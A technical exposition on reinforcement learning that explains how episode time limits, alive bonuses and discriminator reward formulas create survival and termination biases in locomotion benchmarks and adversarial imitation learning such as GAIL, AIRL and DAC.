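TD3 is one of the algorithms that store past steps in a *replay buffer* and learn from them many times. Zhang and Sutton reported in 2017 that too large a buffer can badly hurt learning. Pardo and colleagues suspected that timeouts were part of the cause, so they repeated one of their tests. An agent had to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal on a grid, with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. They averaged the results over 30 runs.

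In this task, a timeout recorded as a termination has a target of −1, the same as the step that reaches the goal. The records in the replay buffer therefore make each place where the agent ran out of time look like the goal. As the agent improves, it times out less often and in different places, but with a large buffer it keeps training on the old records.

The team first reproduced the rapid drop in performance as the replay buffer grew. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, the agent learned much faster and buffer size made almost no difference. So at least in this test, the apparent weakness of replay came mostly from the end signal. However, the test used a small grid and a table of values, and the paper is inconsistent about whether rewards were discounted.

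### How large should the alive bonus be?

The bonus alone can make standing still worthwhile, so a robot may do it even when its value estimates are correct. This can happen even with an algorithm that estimates no values. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained the same MuJoCo robots with such an algorithm. It makes small random changes to the policy, runs whole episodes with each version, and moves the policy towards the changes that scored higher.

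The Humanoid receives 5 points for every step on which it has not fallen, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns 5,000, minus a small penalty for effort. Toppling forward at the end raises the total above 5,000. Other researchers had measured how fast an algorithm learns by the number of episodes it takes to reach 2,500 or 5,280 points. Mania and colleagues did not consider these thresholds meaningful for walking, and used 6,000. Their own best policies averaged more than 11,500 points, of which up to 5,000 came from the bonus for staying upright.

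With the bonus in place, their method found policies that stood still for all 1,000 steps. A robot learning to walk has to try movements that at first make it fall, and each early fall loses the bonus for the rest of the episode. They therefore subtracted the bonus during training and put it back for evaluation, so their scores were comparable with everyone else's. They guessed that the designers had added it to help agents that choose their actions partly at random. The randomness keeps such an agent moving, so it is less likely to settle on standing still.

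Reda and colleagues trained Walker2D with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per time step and left the bonus out of the test scores. A bonus of 1, the simulator's default, did much better than the other two. With no bonus the robot fell forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without ever taking a step. As in the example of the goal and the pit, the bonus has to fall within a certain range, and the robot fails in different ways above and below it.

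Setting the bonus to zero helped random search get past standing still in one study, but in the other it made a basic gait too hard for TD3 to discover. The studies also used different simulators, and neither team ran the other's algorithm, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain. Reda and colleagues warn that other algorithms may respond differently. The right bonus seems to depend on the learning algorithm, which makes it more an aid to training than a description of what the designer wants.

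How easily a robot can stand still also matters. In most of these benchmarks, the agent sets the force at each joint. Reda and colleagues also tried letting it choose a target angle for each joint, with a simple controller supplying the force. Standing then requires only one constant set of angles, and more robots got stuck doing it, especially Walker2D. The researchers got Walker2D moving without changing the bonus by starting its early training from a wide range of poses, then returning to the usual starting pose once it had a basic gait.

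A large bonus can also make a benchmark too easy. On Hopper, staying upright and succeeding are so closely linked that even an untrained imitation-learning reward can produce a working policy.

### Showing the clock or hiding the limit

The time-aware Hopper and the one that hopped for two hours learned from the same kind of short episode, but they solved different problems. The time-aware Hopper would have fallen if the simulation had continued after the photo finish, so its behavior, though fine for a sprint, is useless for a robot that has to keep going.

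Whether to show an agent its time limit depends on what happens after the limit when the agent is in use. If nothing after that point counts, hiding the deadline makes the agent plan for rewards it will never collect and miss any move that is worthwhile only at the end. If the work goes on, showing the deadline and treating it as final teaches the agent to wreck its position just before time runs out. The 20-second limit of a typical training episode won't apply to a robot that later walks across a building site, so its designer should hide it.

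Each remedy has drawbacks. A policy that takes the remaining time as an input needs a sensible value for that input when it is in use, and a task without a deadline doesn't provide one. Pardo and colleagues also note that if every episode starts the same way and nothing random happens, an agent can learn a sequence of actions that depends only on the time. Such a policy may be easier to learn, but it would not react if something pushed the robot. Hiding the limit relies on the value estimate, which can be poor early in training.

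Using both at once is a mistake. The learner would have to bootstrap from a state with zero time left, but no step ever starts there, so it has no data to estimate that state's value.

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another way to hide a time limit, by letting training episodes run past it until the remaining rewards are too heavily discounted to matter. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, all later rewards together are worth at most 100 × 0.99ⁿ after n extra steps. This method avoids relying on an uncertain estimate where the episode is cut off, but bringing that bound below 1 takes 459 extra steps, almost half the length of a standard 1,000-step episode.

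Episodes can be cut short for reasons other than a time limit, and Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping after any early ending that does not come from the environment itself. Pronovost and colleagues fine-tuned a policy that already worked, under an expert who could trigger an emergency stop. In one test they set the new reward to zero throughout, so it gave the agent no reason to avoid the stops. When they recorded each stop as a termination, and so did not bootstrap after it, the agent still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. They now record stops as truncations.

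### What robot-learning software does now

The experiments of 2018 to 2020 used small benchmarks and programs that few people still run. The resulting advice about time limits reached robotics largely through *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021). Rudin and colleagues trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once, and could teach one to walk on flat ground in under four minutes.

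Their program typically updated the policy after about half a second of movement per robot, while an episode could last 20 seconds. Many programs had assumed that timeouts never happen or fall only on the last step of a batch of data, which was false here. The robots' observations did not include the time, so their value estimates could not reflect how close a timeout was. Rudin and colleagues therefore changed the standard interface to detect timeouts and bootstrapped whenever one occurred.

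Their code grew into a library that Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues (2025) describe in *RSL-RL*. It handles timeouts correctly by default and works with three major robot simulators, Isaac Lab, MuJoCo Playground and Genesis, so many researchers now get the correction automatically. The library can also end some episodes at random when training begins. Otherwise thousands of robots tend to fall at about the same moment, leaving too little variety in the training data.

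Timeouts are harder to handle with a replay buffer. PPO discards each batch of data after using it, so it can add the estimated future value at the timeout. In a buffer, that number goes out of date as the estimates and the policy change. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, therefore store the state just before the reset and recalculate its value each time the program uses the record. Their version of soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer, matched or beat PPO's rewards on seven legged robots. They also changed the exploration settings, joint movement limits and return calculation, and did not test the timeout correction separately, so its share of the gain is unknown.

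General-purpose libraries have moved the same way. *Jaxnasium* (2026) reports terminations and truncations separately and keeps the final observation of each episode for bootstrapping. Gymnax, a similar but older library, has had separate flags since version 1.0. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* calls bootstrapping at time limits standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored data. But when Zehnder compared his library with PufferLib, which is built for very fast training, he found that PufferLib had a single flag for both kinds of ending and no way to supply a value at a timeout.

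### The alive bonus in current robots

The alive bonus is also still in use. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) tried to use as few reward terms as possible and ended up with fewer than ten, including a reward for each step without a fall. An episode ends when anything other than a foot touches the ground. Penalties for jerky movement or poor posture start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up for longer.

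The robot has less incentive to stand still in this task than in the old benchmarks, because the main reward is for matching a commanded velocity. If it stands when commanded to walk, it keeps its alive bonus but loses much of that main reward. In a fifth of cases the commanded velocity is zero, so the robot should stand still.

*HuMBLE* (2026), another humanoid project, uses a constant survival reward to discourage early endings and to keep the total reward positive. A positive total matters because a robot that loses points on every step does best by falling over quickly. A survival bonus does not guarantee a positive total, however. The reward in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives 1 point for survival and up to 4.5 for copying a reference movement, but subtracts 10 for each joint outside its permitted range. A robot with one joint out of range therefore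 loses at least 4.5 points per step, however well it copies the movement.

Other designers use a penalty for falling instead. Sabatini and colleagues reused rewards that deduct 200 when either of their two humanoids falls, and nothing for a timeout. If the learner handles timeouts correctly, this creates the same incentive as an alive bonus. A robot that falls loses all its future bonuses, and a bonus of b per step is worth b/(1 − γ) in total. At their γ of 0.97, a penalty of 200 therefore has the same effect as a bonus of 6 per step. That is three times the most that one of the humanoids, the Unitree H1, can earn per step for following its speed and turning commands. The H1 still learned to follow them, because a robot that can walk without falling avoids the penalty just as well as one that stands still, and their scores then depend on how well they follow the commands.

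A bonus set for one robot can fail on another. *PhySA* (2026) describes a reward that its developers moved from the simulated Humanoid to the Unitree G1, a smaller robot. The program counted a robot as upright if its height was at least 1.1 metres, but the G1 measures 0.793 metres by the same standard when it stands straight, so it could never earn the bonus and lost 10 points on every step. If a fall ends the episode, the best policy under such a reward is to fall at once. They replaced the fixed height with a fraction of each robot's standing height, which set the G1's threshold at 0.61 metres. The share of steps that earned the bonus rose from zero to 94.1%, but the G1 still did not show the smoother movement they had hoped to reproduce.

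## Adversarial imitation learning and the reward for staying alive

The designers of the walking robots chose their alive bonus and could change it. In imitation learning, the formula that turns an expert's recordings into a reward can add a similar bonus, even if nobody intended it.

The simplest form of imitation learning is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It needs no practice in the environment. But small mistakes take the learner into states the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse, so the errors build up. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, a method that lets the learner practise and rewards it for steps that resemble the expert's.

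### How GAIL turns recordings into a reward

GAIL trains two neural networks against each other. One is the policy. The other is the *discriminator*, a classifier that takes a state and an action and outputs D, the probability that the pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that the pair came from the learner.) Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner acts in the environment, and the program records its states and actions.
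2. The program adjusts the discriminator to raise D on the expert's pairs and lower it on the learner's.
3. The program uses D to calculate a reward for each of the learner's steps. A higher D gives a higher reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the return.

For a pair that makes up a share e of the expert's data and a share l of the learner's, the best possible discriminator outputs D = e/(e + l). D is 1 for a pair that only the expert produces, 0 for one that only the learner produces, and 0.5 for one that is equally common in both. If the learner copies the expert perfectly, D is 0.5 everywhere.

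In theory, this procedure brings the learner's *occupancy measure* as close as possible to the expert's. The occupancy measure is how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Two policies with the same occupancy measure are the same policy, so a learner that matches the expert's measure imitates the expert perfectly.

However, Ho and Ermon derive this for tasks that go on forever. At γ = 0.99, the discounted visits of every policy add up to 100. If an episode ends after 10 steps, those steps account for only 9.6 visits, and the absorbing state accounts for the other 90.4. A program that ignores everything after the end therefore leaves out most of the visits that the derivation requires it to compare.

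### Three formulas with different signs

The reward in step 3 usually takes one of three forms. All of them increase with D, but they differ in sign. With natural logarithms, they give these values:

| D | −log(1−D) | log D | log D − log(1−D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

Ho and Ermon used the reward −log(1−D), which is always positive. Their derivation allows only costs that are negative everywhere, which means rewards that are positive everywhere. The reward log D is always negative, and log D − log(1−D) can be positive or negative.

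If all episodes have the same length, the choice of reward formula is fairly harmless. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) explain in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that each formula then corresponds to a different way of measuring the distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's.

The sign of the reward matters when the learner can affect the episode's length. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that GAIL and its successors implicitly give the absorbing state a reward of zero. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a simulated robot already walks so much like the expert that D is 0.5 at every step. With the reward −log(1−D), walking on forever is worth 0.69 × 100 = 69 and ending the episode is worth 0, which creates a survival bias. With log D, walking on forever is worth −69, so the robot can raise its return by falling over.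 The fall may look nothing like the expert, but a step with D = 0.01 lowers the return by only 4.6. This termination bias, like the survival bias, does not depend on what the expert did.

The third formula comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed for a different purpose. They wanted to recover the expert's reward in a form that engineers could reuse after the environment had changed. GAIL's discriminator cannot provide this, because it outputs 0.5 everywhere once training has succeeded. AIRL's discriminator has a special structure:

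D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy chooses action a in state s, and f is a function that the program learns. The reward log D − log(1−D) simplifies to f − log π(a|s). Fu and colleagues write f as the sum of a reward term g and a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s) to separate the reward from the effects of the environment. The shaping term has the same form as the potential-based shaping used in driving.

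They prove that g recovers the true reward up to an added constant if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. In a variable-horizon task, that constant alone can produce the wrong behaviour.

AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but it still tends to create a termination bias early in training. An untrained learner is easy to distinguish from the expert, so D is low and most rewards are negative. According to Kostrikov and colleagues, learners then commonly finish episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert.

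### A loop that beats the expert's path

To show how the positive formula goes wrong, Kostrikov and colleagues use a task with three states. From s₁ the agent can move to s₂. From s₂ it can go back to s₁ or on to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert goes straight from s₁ to s₂ to the goal. The learner could instead go back once, following the path s₁, s₂, s₁, s₂, goal.

Let r₁ be the reward for moving from s₁ to s₂, and r₂ the reward for moving from s₂ to the goal. The expert never moves back from s₂ to s₁, so D is 0 for that step and −log(1−D) is also 0. The returns are:

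- expert's path: r₁ + γr₂
- path with a loop: r₁ + γ²r₁ + γ³r₂

The loop therefore loses only if

r₁ < r₂ × (1 − γ²)/γ

At γ = 0.99, r₁ would have to be less than about 0.02 times r₂.

A discriminator trained on the expert and the looping learner gives a very different ratio. The move from s₁ to s₂ is one of the expert's two steps and two of the learner's four, so D is 1/2. The move to the goal is one of the expert's two steps but only one of the learner's four, so D is 2/3. The rewards are r₁ = −log(1/2) = 0.69 and r₂ = −log(1/3) = 1.10, so r₁/r₂ is about 0.63. The paper gives 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms with the same ratio. The loop returns 2.44 and the expert's path 1.78, and a second loop would return even more if the rewards stayed the same.

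With these rewards, the expert's path has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73. A reward ten steps away would then count for only about 4% of its value, so lowering the discount factor is impractical for long tasks.

AIRL's formula solves this problem. The step back has a D close to zero, so its reward is negative (−4.6 if D is 0.01). The extra move from s₁ to s₂ has a D of 0.5, so it earns no reward to offset that loss. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) recommends a formula whose rewards can be positive or negative, and reports successful imitation in tasks with one or several kinds of ending. But changing the formula alone leaves the absorbing state's reward at zero, so a robot that loses points early in training can still gain by falling.

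### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues instead use the discriminator to determine the value of an ending. Their algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), adds an indicator to every observation. The indicator is 0 during the episode and 1 in the absorbing state, where all the other numbers in the observation are 0. When an expert's or learner's episode reaches a terminal state, the program records a step into the absorbing state, then a step from the absorbing state to itself. The discriminator can then calculate D for the absorbing state, and the usual formula converts D into a reward, rₐ.

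Since the agent never leaves the absorbing state, it collects rₐ at every later step. Seen from the last real step, the total is

γrₐ + γ²rₐ + γ³rₐ + … = rₐ × γ/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the learned reward therefore has a total weight of 99.

This is enough to change the result in the three-state task. If D is 0.5 in the absorbing state, rₐ is 0.69. The expert's path then returns 69.7, and the loop returns only 69.0 because its rewards after the goal start two steps later. With the other rewards unchanged, the expert's path has the higher return as long as D is above about 0.29 in the absorbing state.

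The same mechanism can discourage a robot from falling. If an expert walker never falls, the absorbing state never appears in its recordings but appears often in those of a clumsy learner, so D is close to zero in that state. With AIRL's formula and D = 0.01, the penalty for a fall is 4.6 × 99, or about 455 points. In a task where the expert finishes by reaching a goal, its recordings do contain the absorbing state, so the learner faces no such penalty for finishing. The designer does not have to specify which kind of task it is.

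DAC adds the absorbing state only after termination, not after truncation by a time limit. If a program also added it when a time limit stopped the expert, a completed walk would appear to end the same way as a fall, and the discriminator might penalise falling less.

A simpler version of the correction would add rₐ × γ/(1 − γ) directly to the last reward of the episode, instead of having the learner estimate the absorbing state's value by bootstrapping. Kostrikov and colleagues tried this and found it much less stable, though they do not explain why. A likely reason is that γ/(1 − γ) is 99 when γ = 0.99, so small changes in rₐ have a large effect. The discriminator keeps changing during training, and if rₐ rises by 0.1, the target for the last step immediately rises by 9.9. With bootstrapping, the target for the absorbing state rises by only 0.1 at first, and the rest builds up over many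 updates. If rₐ falls again in the meantime, much of the change never affects the policy.

The weight also depends heavily on the discount factor, rising from about 32 at γ = 0.97 to 332 at γ = 0.997. Orsini and colleagues tested a range of discount factors for imitation. They found that this was one of the most important settings and that values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked well on all their tasks.

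### A Hopper with no demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues measured the survival bias by removing everything else from the reward. They used an untrained discriminator with its output fixed at 0.5 for every state and action. With −log(1−D) as the reward, the Hopper agent received 0.69 per step until it fell. The agent had no information about the expert, yet it scored around 1,000 on the task's own reward, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning.

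A robot may be able to get this score without hopping, because Hopper's own reward includes 1 point for every step without a fall. Standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps would therefore earn about 1,000. The paper does not describe how the robot moved.

The next experiment used tasks that the agent should finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks or push one block next to another. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset recorded the demonstrations by steering the gripper. With −log(1−D) and no reward for the absorbing state, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. DAC learned the tasks quickly from the same kind of human demonstrations.

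The absorbing state may not explain the whole gap, because the published version of DAC uses AIRL's formula and the comparison may therefore have changed both the formula and the treatment of endings. In a separate experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues kept AIRL's discriminator and compared training with and without a learned reward for the absorbing state. They present the learning curves as evidence that AIRL also needs this correction, because without it AIRL's negative rewards can cause episodes to end early.

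DAC also learns from a replay buffer, which reduced the interaction with the environment it needed by a factor of about ten on average. That improvement is largely separate from the bias.

### How much of GAIL's success was imitation?

Beating behavioural cloning is a common test of imitation methods, but on Hopper it is weak evidence of imitation, because an agent rewarded by an untrained discriminator can score about 1,000 without any demonstrations. In Ho and Ermon's tests, cloning matched that score only when it had 11 demonstrations. With four demonstrations of about 50 steps each, cloning scored 51 and GAIL scored 3,614, compared with 3,571 for the expert.

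The test was also designed to be difficult for cloning. Kostrikov and colleagues, who copied its set-up, kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make imitation harder. They note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it has the full demonstrations.

Still, a survival bias does not explain all of GAIL's result on Hopper. GAIL scored more than three times as much as the agent with the fixed discriminator, although the two experiments used different learning algorithms. The best evidence that GAIL really imitates the expert comes from HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts the same number of steps, so a survival or termination bias cannot help. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored 4,516 on HalfCheetah, compared with 4,463 for the expert and −494 for behavioral cloning.

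A survival bias does not always prevent an agent from finishing, either. MountainCar ends on success, so a positive reward should encourage the car to delay. With one demonstration, GAIL scored about −102, close to the expert's −99 and far above the −200 of a random policy. Evidently, either the incentive to delay was too weak to spoil the result, or the detours that would have collected more reward were too hard to find.

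An alive bonus in the benchmark's reward can make poor imitation look respectable, as in Ho and Ermon's Humanoid results. They compared GAIL with two older methods that match averages of chosen features of the expert's behaviour. The older methods scored between 5,093 and 5,412, more than half of the expert's 9,575. But a Humanoid can earn nearly 5,000 by standing still, so those scores may reflect little more than an ability to stay upright. GAIL scored over 10,100, more than twice what a Humanoid can earn by standing still.

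### Testing the formulas on a larger scale

Orsini and colleagues tested the correction much more broadly. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, using many random combinations of settings, and compared how well each choice could perform when the other settings were good. In all five tasks where episode length varied, longer episodes were associated with better behaviour.

On those five tasks, −log(1−D) did much better than the other formulas when the absorbing state had no learned reward. This advantage disappeared when the absorbing state's reward was learned. Orsini and colleagues conclude that without this correction, much of the learning came from the reward's bias rather than from imitation. They call the correction crucial for tasks whose episodes vary in length.

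With the correction, AIRL's formula did best on every task where the demonstrations came from a trained agent, and log D did only slightly worse. But −log(1−D) did best on two tasks where people had controlled a robotic hand to open a door or hammer a nail. The people had stopped recording when they considered the task complete, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the agent could not stop when the expert did, however good its policy was.

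Orsini and colleagues suspect that −log(1−D) works better with such mismatches because it corresponds to a distance measure that limits the penalty for any single difference from the expert. AIRL's formula corresponds to a measure that can penalise a state without limit if the expert never visits it. The researchers had human demonstrations for only two tasks, so they do not generalise from this result.

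### A study that doubts the survival bias

Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested eight formulas on six tasks and came to a different view. These are the results for four of the formulas with GAIL and the PPO algorithm. A score of 1 is roughly the expert's level:

| Task | −log(1−D) | log D | log D − log(1−D) | exp(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
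| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Walker2D | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Because the reward −log(1−D) worked on all six tasks, Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had thought, and that the bias from negative rewards is much more common.

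The choice of tasks largely explains this result. HalfCheetah and Reacher, in which a small arm moves its tip to a target, have episodes of fixed length. On each, the scores of all eight formulas are within 0.04 of each other. In the other four tasks, a fall ends the episode early, so an incentive to survive helps the agent. A survival bias hurts the agent in tasks it should finish quickly, such as those with the robot arm.

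The exp(D) column suggests that a large enough survival bias can hurt even a walking robot. This reward ranges from 1 to about 2.72, so a step that looks nothing like the expert still earns more than a third of the maximum. A reward equal to D itself, which ranges from 0 to 1, scored between 0.90 and 1.11 on the same four tasks. Wang suspects that exp(D) harms learning early in training because it gives at least 1 point even to steps that are obviously not the expert's. The large alive bonus that made Walker2D balance without taking a step had a similar effect.

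How well AIRL's formula works also depends on the learning algorithm. On BipedalWalker, it did poorly with PPO but very well with TD3. The log D reward, which is always negative, failed on this task with all four combinations of discriminator and learning algorithm that Wang tried.

### Endings in the methods of 2026

The same omission occurs outside imitation learning. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals by predicting which states they will visit later. When a failure ends an episode, the training data contain only the states before it. The standard method compares those states with one another but does not account for how much of the future the failure cut off, so it overestimates the value of risky behaviour. In the earlier example, it would include the 9.6 units of discounted time before the end and leave out the 90.4 lost after it.

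The paper's correction estimates the agent's expected discounted survival time and includes it in both the value estimates and the policy update. Its only extra input is whether an episode ended in failure. Agents trained this way survived more often and reached more goals in navigation and locomotion tasks. The method still handles time limits incompletely, because it counts an agent as having survived if the recording stops before any failure.

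*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) deals with endings by controlling the sign of the reward. The method improves a large pretrained robot model, π0.5, by training a smaller policy alongside it and averaging the two policies' actions. The reward comes from behavioural cloning and needs no discriminator. It is positive if the cloned policy is more likely to choose the action than a uniform random policy, and negative if it is less likely. In unfamiliar states the reward is about zero.

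In Scherer and colleagues' simulated tasks, the robot enters an absorbing state when it succeeds. If rewards were positive, the robot could gain by staying close to the expert's behaviour without ever completing the task. They therefore subtract the highest reward in the demonstrations from every reward, and clip the result so that it is always negative. The robot then receives a negative reward at every step until it succeeds, as the maze robot did with its −1 per step.

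The success rate rose from 14% to 92% on a threading task, but only from 22% to 27% on a long assembly task. The researchers did not test the change of sign separately, so its contribution is unknown. Changing the sign is simpler than learning a reward for the absorbing state, and it avoids giving a changing estimate a weight of 99. But it deliberately creates a termination bias, which is safe only if success is the only way to end the episode early. If dropping an object also ended the episode, the robot could drop it to stop receiving negative rewards.

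## Imitation in tasks with more than one way to end

Many tasks can end in failure as well as success, for example when a robot breaks the glass it was supposed to pick up. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara tested such tasks in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), which recommends rewards that can be positive or negative. Most earlier imitation research used tasks with only one kind of early ending, such as a fall or a success, where an agent can learn much of the task from a constant reward with the right sign. If an episode can end both ways, a constant penalty makes the agent rush to the nearest ending, even if it is a failure.

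### Five grid tasks

The tests used five tasks from Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal square. In DoorKey, it has to pick up a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. Apart from the time limit, only success ends these two tasks. The other three can also end in failure:

- GoToDoor has four doors of different colours. Opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success.
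- In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one. Opening the blue door ends the episode either way.
- In DistShift, the agent has to cross a room to a goal. Touching the lava near the walls also ends the episode.

A trained agent supplied 1,000 recordings, each about ten steps long. The positions and colours of the objects varied between episodes, so the learner could not memorise a route. Jena and colleagues also disabled Minigrid's "done" action, so that only events in the environment could end an episode early.

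### When looping beats finishing

To show how a positive reward fails, Jena and colleagues imagine a perfect discriminator that gives a reward R for each expert action and 0 for anything else. The expert finishes in p steps. A learner could copy the first p − 1 steps and then alternate for ever between a wrong action and the expert action that undoes it. Both paths earn the same up to that point. Seen from there, the remaining returns are:

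- finishing: R
- looping: 0 + γR + 0 + γ³R + … = R × γ/(1 − γ²)

Looping earns more than finishing when γ is greater than 1 − γ², which happens at any γ above 0.618. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth 0.99/0.0199, or about 50 times the reward for the last step. The length of the expert's path makes no difference. The threshold in the three-state task was higher, at 0.73, because the discriminator there gave a larger reward for reaching the goal than for the step before it.

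A time limit makes the loop less valuable, but not by enough to make the last step worth more. If the expert needs ten steps and the episode stops for good after 100, the loop is still worth about 30 times as much as the last step.

### The argument for rewards of either sign

The proposed remedy is AIRL's formula, log D − log(1−D), which Jena and colleagues call a *neutral* reward. In their simplified version, an expert action earns R and any other action earns −R. The remaining returns are then:

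- finishing: R
- looping: −R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ)
- ending the episode with a wrong action: −R

At γ = 0.99, the loop returns about −0.5R. Finishing is best at every discount factor, so the reward creates neither a survival bias nor a termination bias. Ending the episode even earlier is worse because the agent misses rewards for expert actions it could have taken.

This argument assumes that the discriminator is always right, that its rewards and penalties are the same size, and that one expert action undoes a wrong one. Suppose instead that a wrong action sends the agent two steps back along the expert's path. The agent can then collect two rewards for every penalty, and at γ = 0.99 the loop is worth about 33R, far more than finishing. A trained discriminator would discourage this loop, because D falls below 0.5 for steps that the learner repeats more often than the expert. But a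 trained discriminator also makes mistakes, and its rewards keep changing.

### What the agents learned

For each combination of reward and task, Jena and colleagues trained agents from three random seeds and recorded 20 trajectories per seed. They trained every agent with PPO, including the DAC agents, although the original DAC learns from a replay buffer. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in success. The two constant rewards come from fixing D at 0.5, so those agents learned nothing from the expert.

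| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1−D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the positive reward −log(1−D), episodes ran to the time limit in all five tasks, and the agents almost never succeeded. This is much stronger evidence of a survival bias than the results on walking robots, where staying alive is part of the task.

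The constant penalty solved Empty without demonstrations, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop losing points. It never worked in RedBlueDoors, presumably because the agent could end the episode sooner by going straight to the blue door. For GoToDoor, the paper reports a success rate of 0.25 in its text but 0.38 in its table. According to the text, the agent opens the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. If the true rate were 0.25, a result as high as 0.38 in 60 episodes would be unlikely, though possible.

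The two-signed reward did best in all three tasks with a wrong ending, but its lead over log D was small. In GoToDoor, the difference between 0.97 and 0.93 is two or three episodes out of 60. The paper states that log D fails when a task has several endings, but its table shows log D succeeding in 83% to 93% of episodes. The reported spreads are across individual trajectories, so they do not show how much the three training runs differed.

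The tasks may have been too short for log D's termination bias to do much harm. At γ = 0.99, copying a ten-step expert with D at 0.5 gives a return of −6.6, which is better than the −11.3 from walking five steps to the wrong door with D at 0.1. If the expert needed 100 steps, copying it would give −44, and the wrong door would be much better. The two-signed reward is zero when D is 0.5, so its advantage over log D should grow with the length of the task, provided the learner already imitates the expert well.

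### One absorbing state for every ending

DAC opened the red door in 26% of GoToDoor episodes, about as often as an agent that always opens the nearest door. Jena and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure. DAC learns a reward for the absorbing state, but that state looks the same after every ending, so the discriminator must assign the same reward after a red door as after a blue one.

The discriminator can still distinguish the doors by the steps that lead up to them, but the reward for the absorbing state can outweigh that difference. Suppose the learner ends its episodes less often than the expert, and D is 0.7 in the absorbing state. AIRL's formula then gives 0.85 per step, or about 84 points in total, whichever door the agent opens. A step that is obviously wrong, with D = 0.01, subtracts only 4.6 points. If the wrong door is five steps closer, getting the 84 points sooner adds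 about 4 points, which nearly cancels the penalty.

With AIRL's formula, this bonus disappears once the learner ends episodes as often as the expert and D falls to 0.5, but with −log(1−D) it would still be worth 69 points. A possible correction is to keep the last observation in the absorbing state, or to label that state with the kind of ending. The discriminator could then learn a high reward after the red door and a low one after the others.

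The shared absorbing state may not explain all of DAC's poor results. DAC also failed in 17% of DoorKey episodes, although that task has no wrong ending. It learned more slowly than the other methods too, and Jena and colleagues suggest that learning a reward for the absorbing state takes extra data. They tested their own PPO version, so the original DAC might have done better. They also point out that DAC requires changes to the environment, which an engineer cannot always make.

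### Is the two-signed reward neutral early in training?

As Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out, AIRL's formula gives mostly negative rewards early in training. The simplified model gives the same result for an unskilled agent. An agent that takes the expert's action with probability q expects a reward of (2q − 1)R per step, which is negative when q is below one half. An agent that chooses at random among six actions loses 0.67R per step on average, so it gains by ending the episode soon. The argument for neutrality is based on comparing the expert's path with a few deliberate departures from it, but an untrained agent cannot yet follow that path.

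This may explain why the two-signed reward worked in Minigrid but scored about zero on Hopper, Walker2D and Ant in Wang's tests with PPO. An untrained walker falls almost immediately, so it quickly learns that falling stops it losing points. An untrained agent in a grid usually needs several correct moves to reach any door, which gives it more time to learn from the discriminator. The reward failed on all three robots whether Wang used 1, 5, 10 or 20 demonstrations.

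Wang considers the earlier evidence for DAC and for neutral rewards one-sided, because the methods handled particular difficulties but did poorly on typical control tasks. Wang's own tests are open to a similar objection, because only one of the six, BipedalWalker, can end early because the agent has succeeded.

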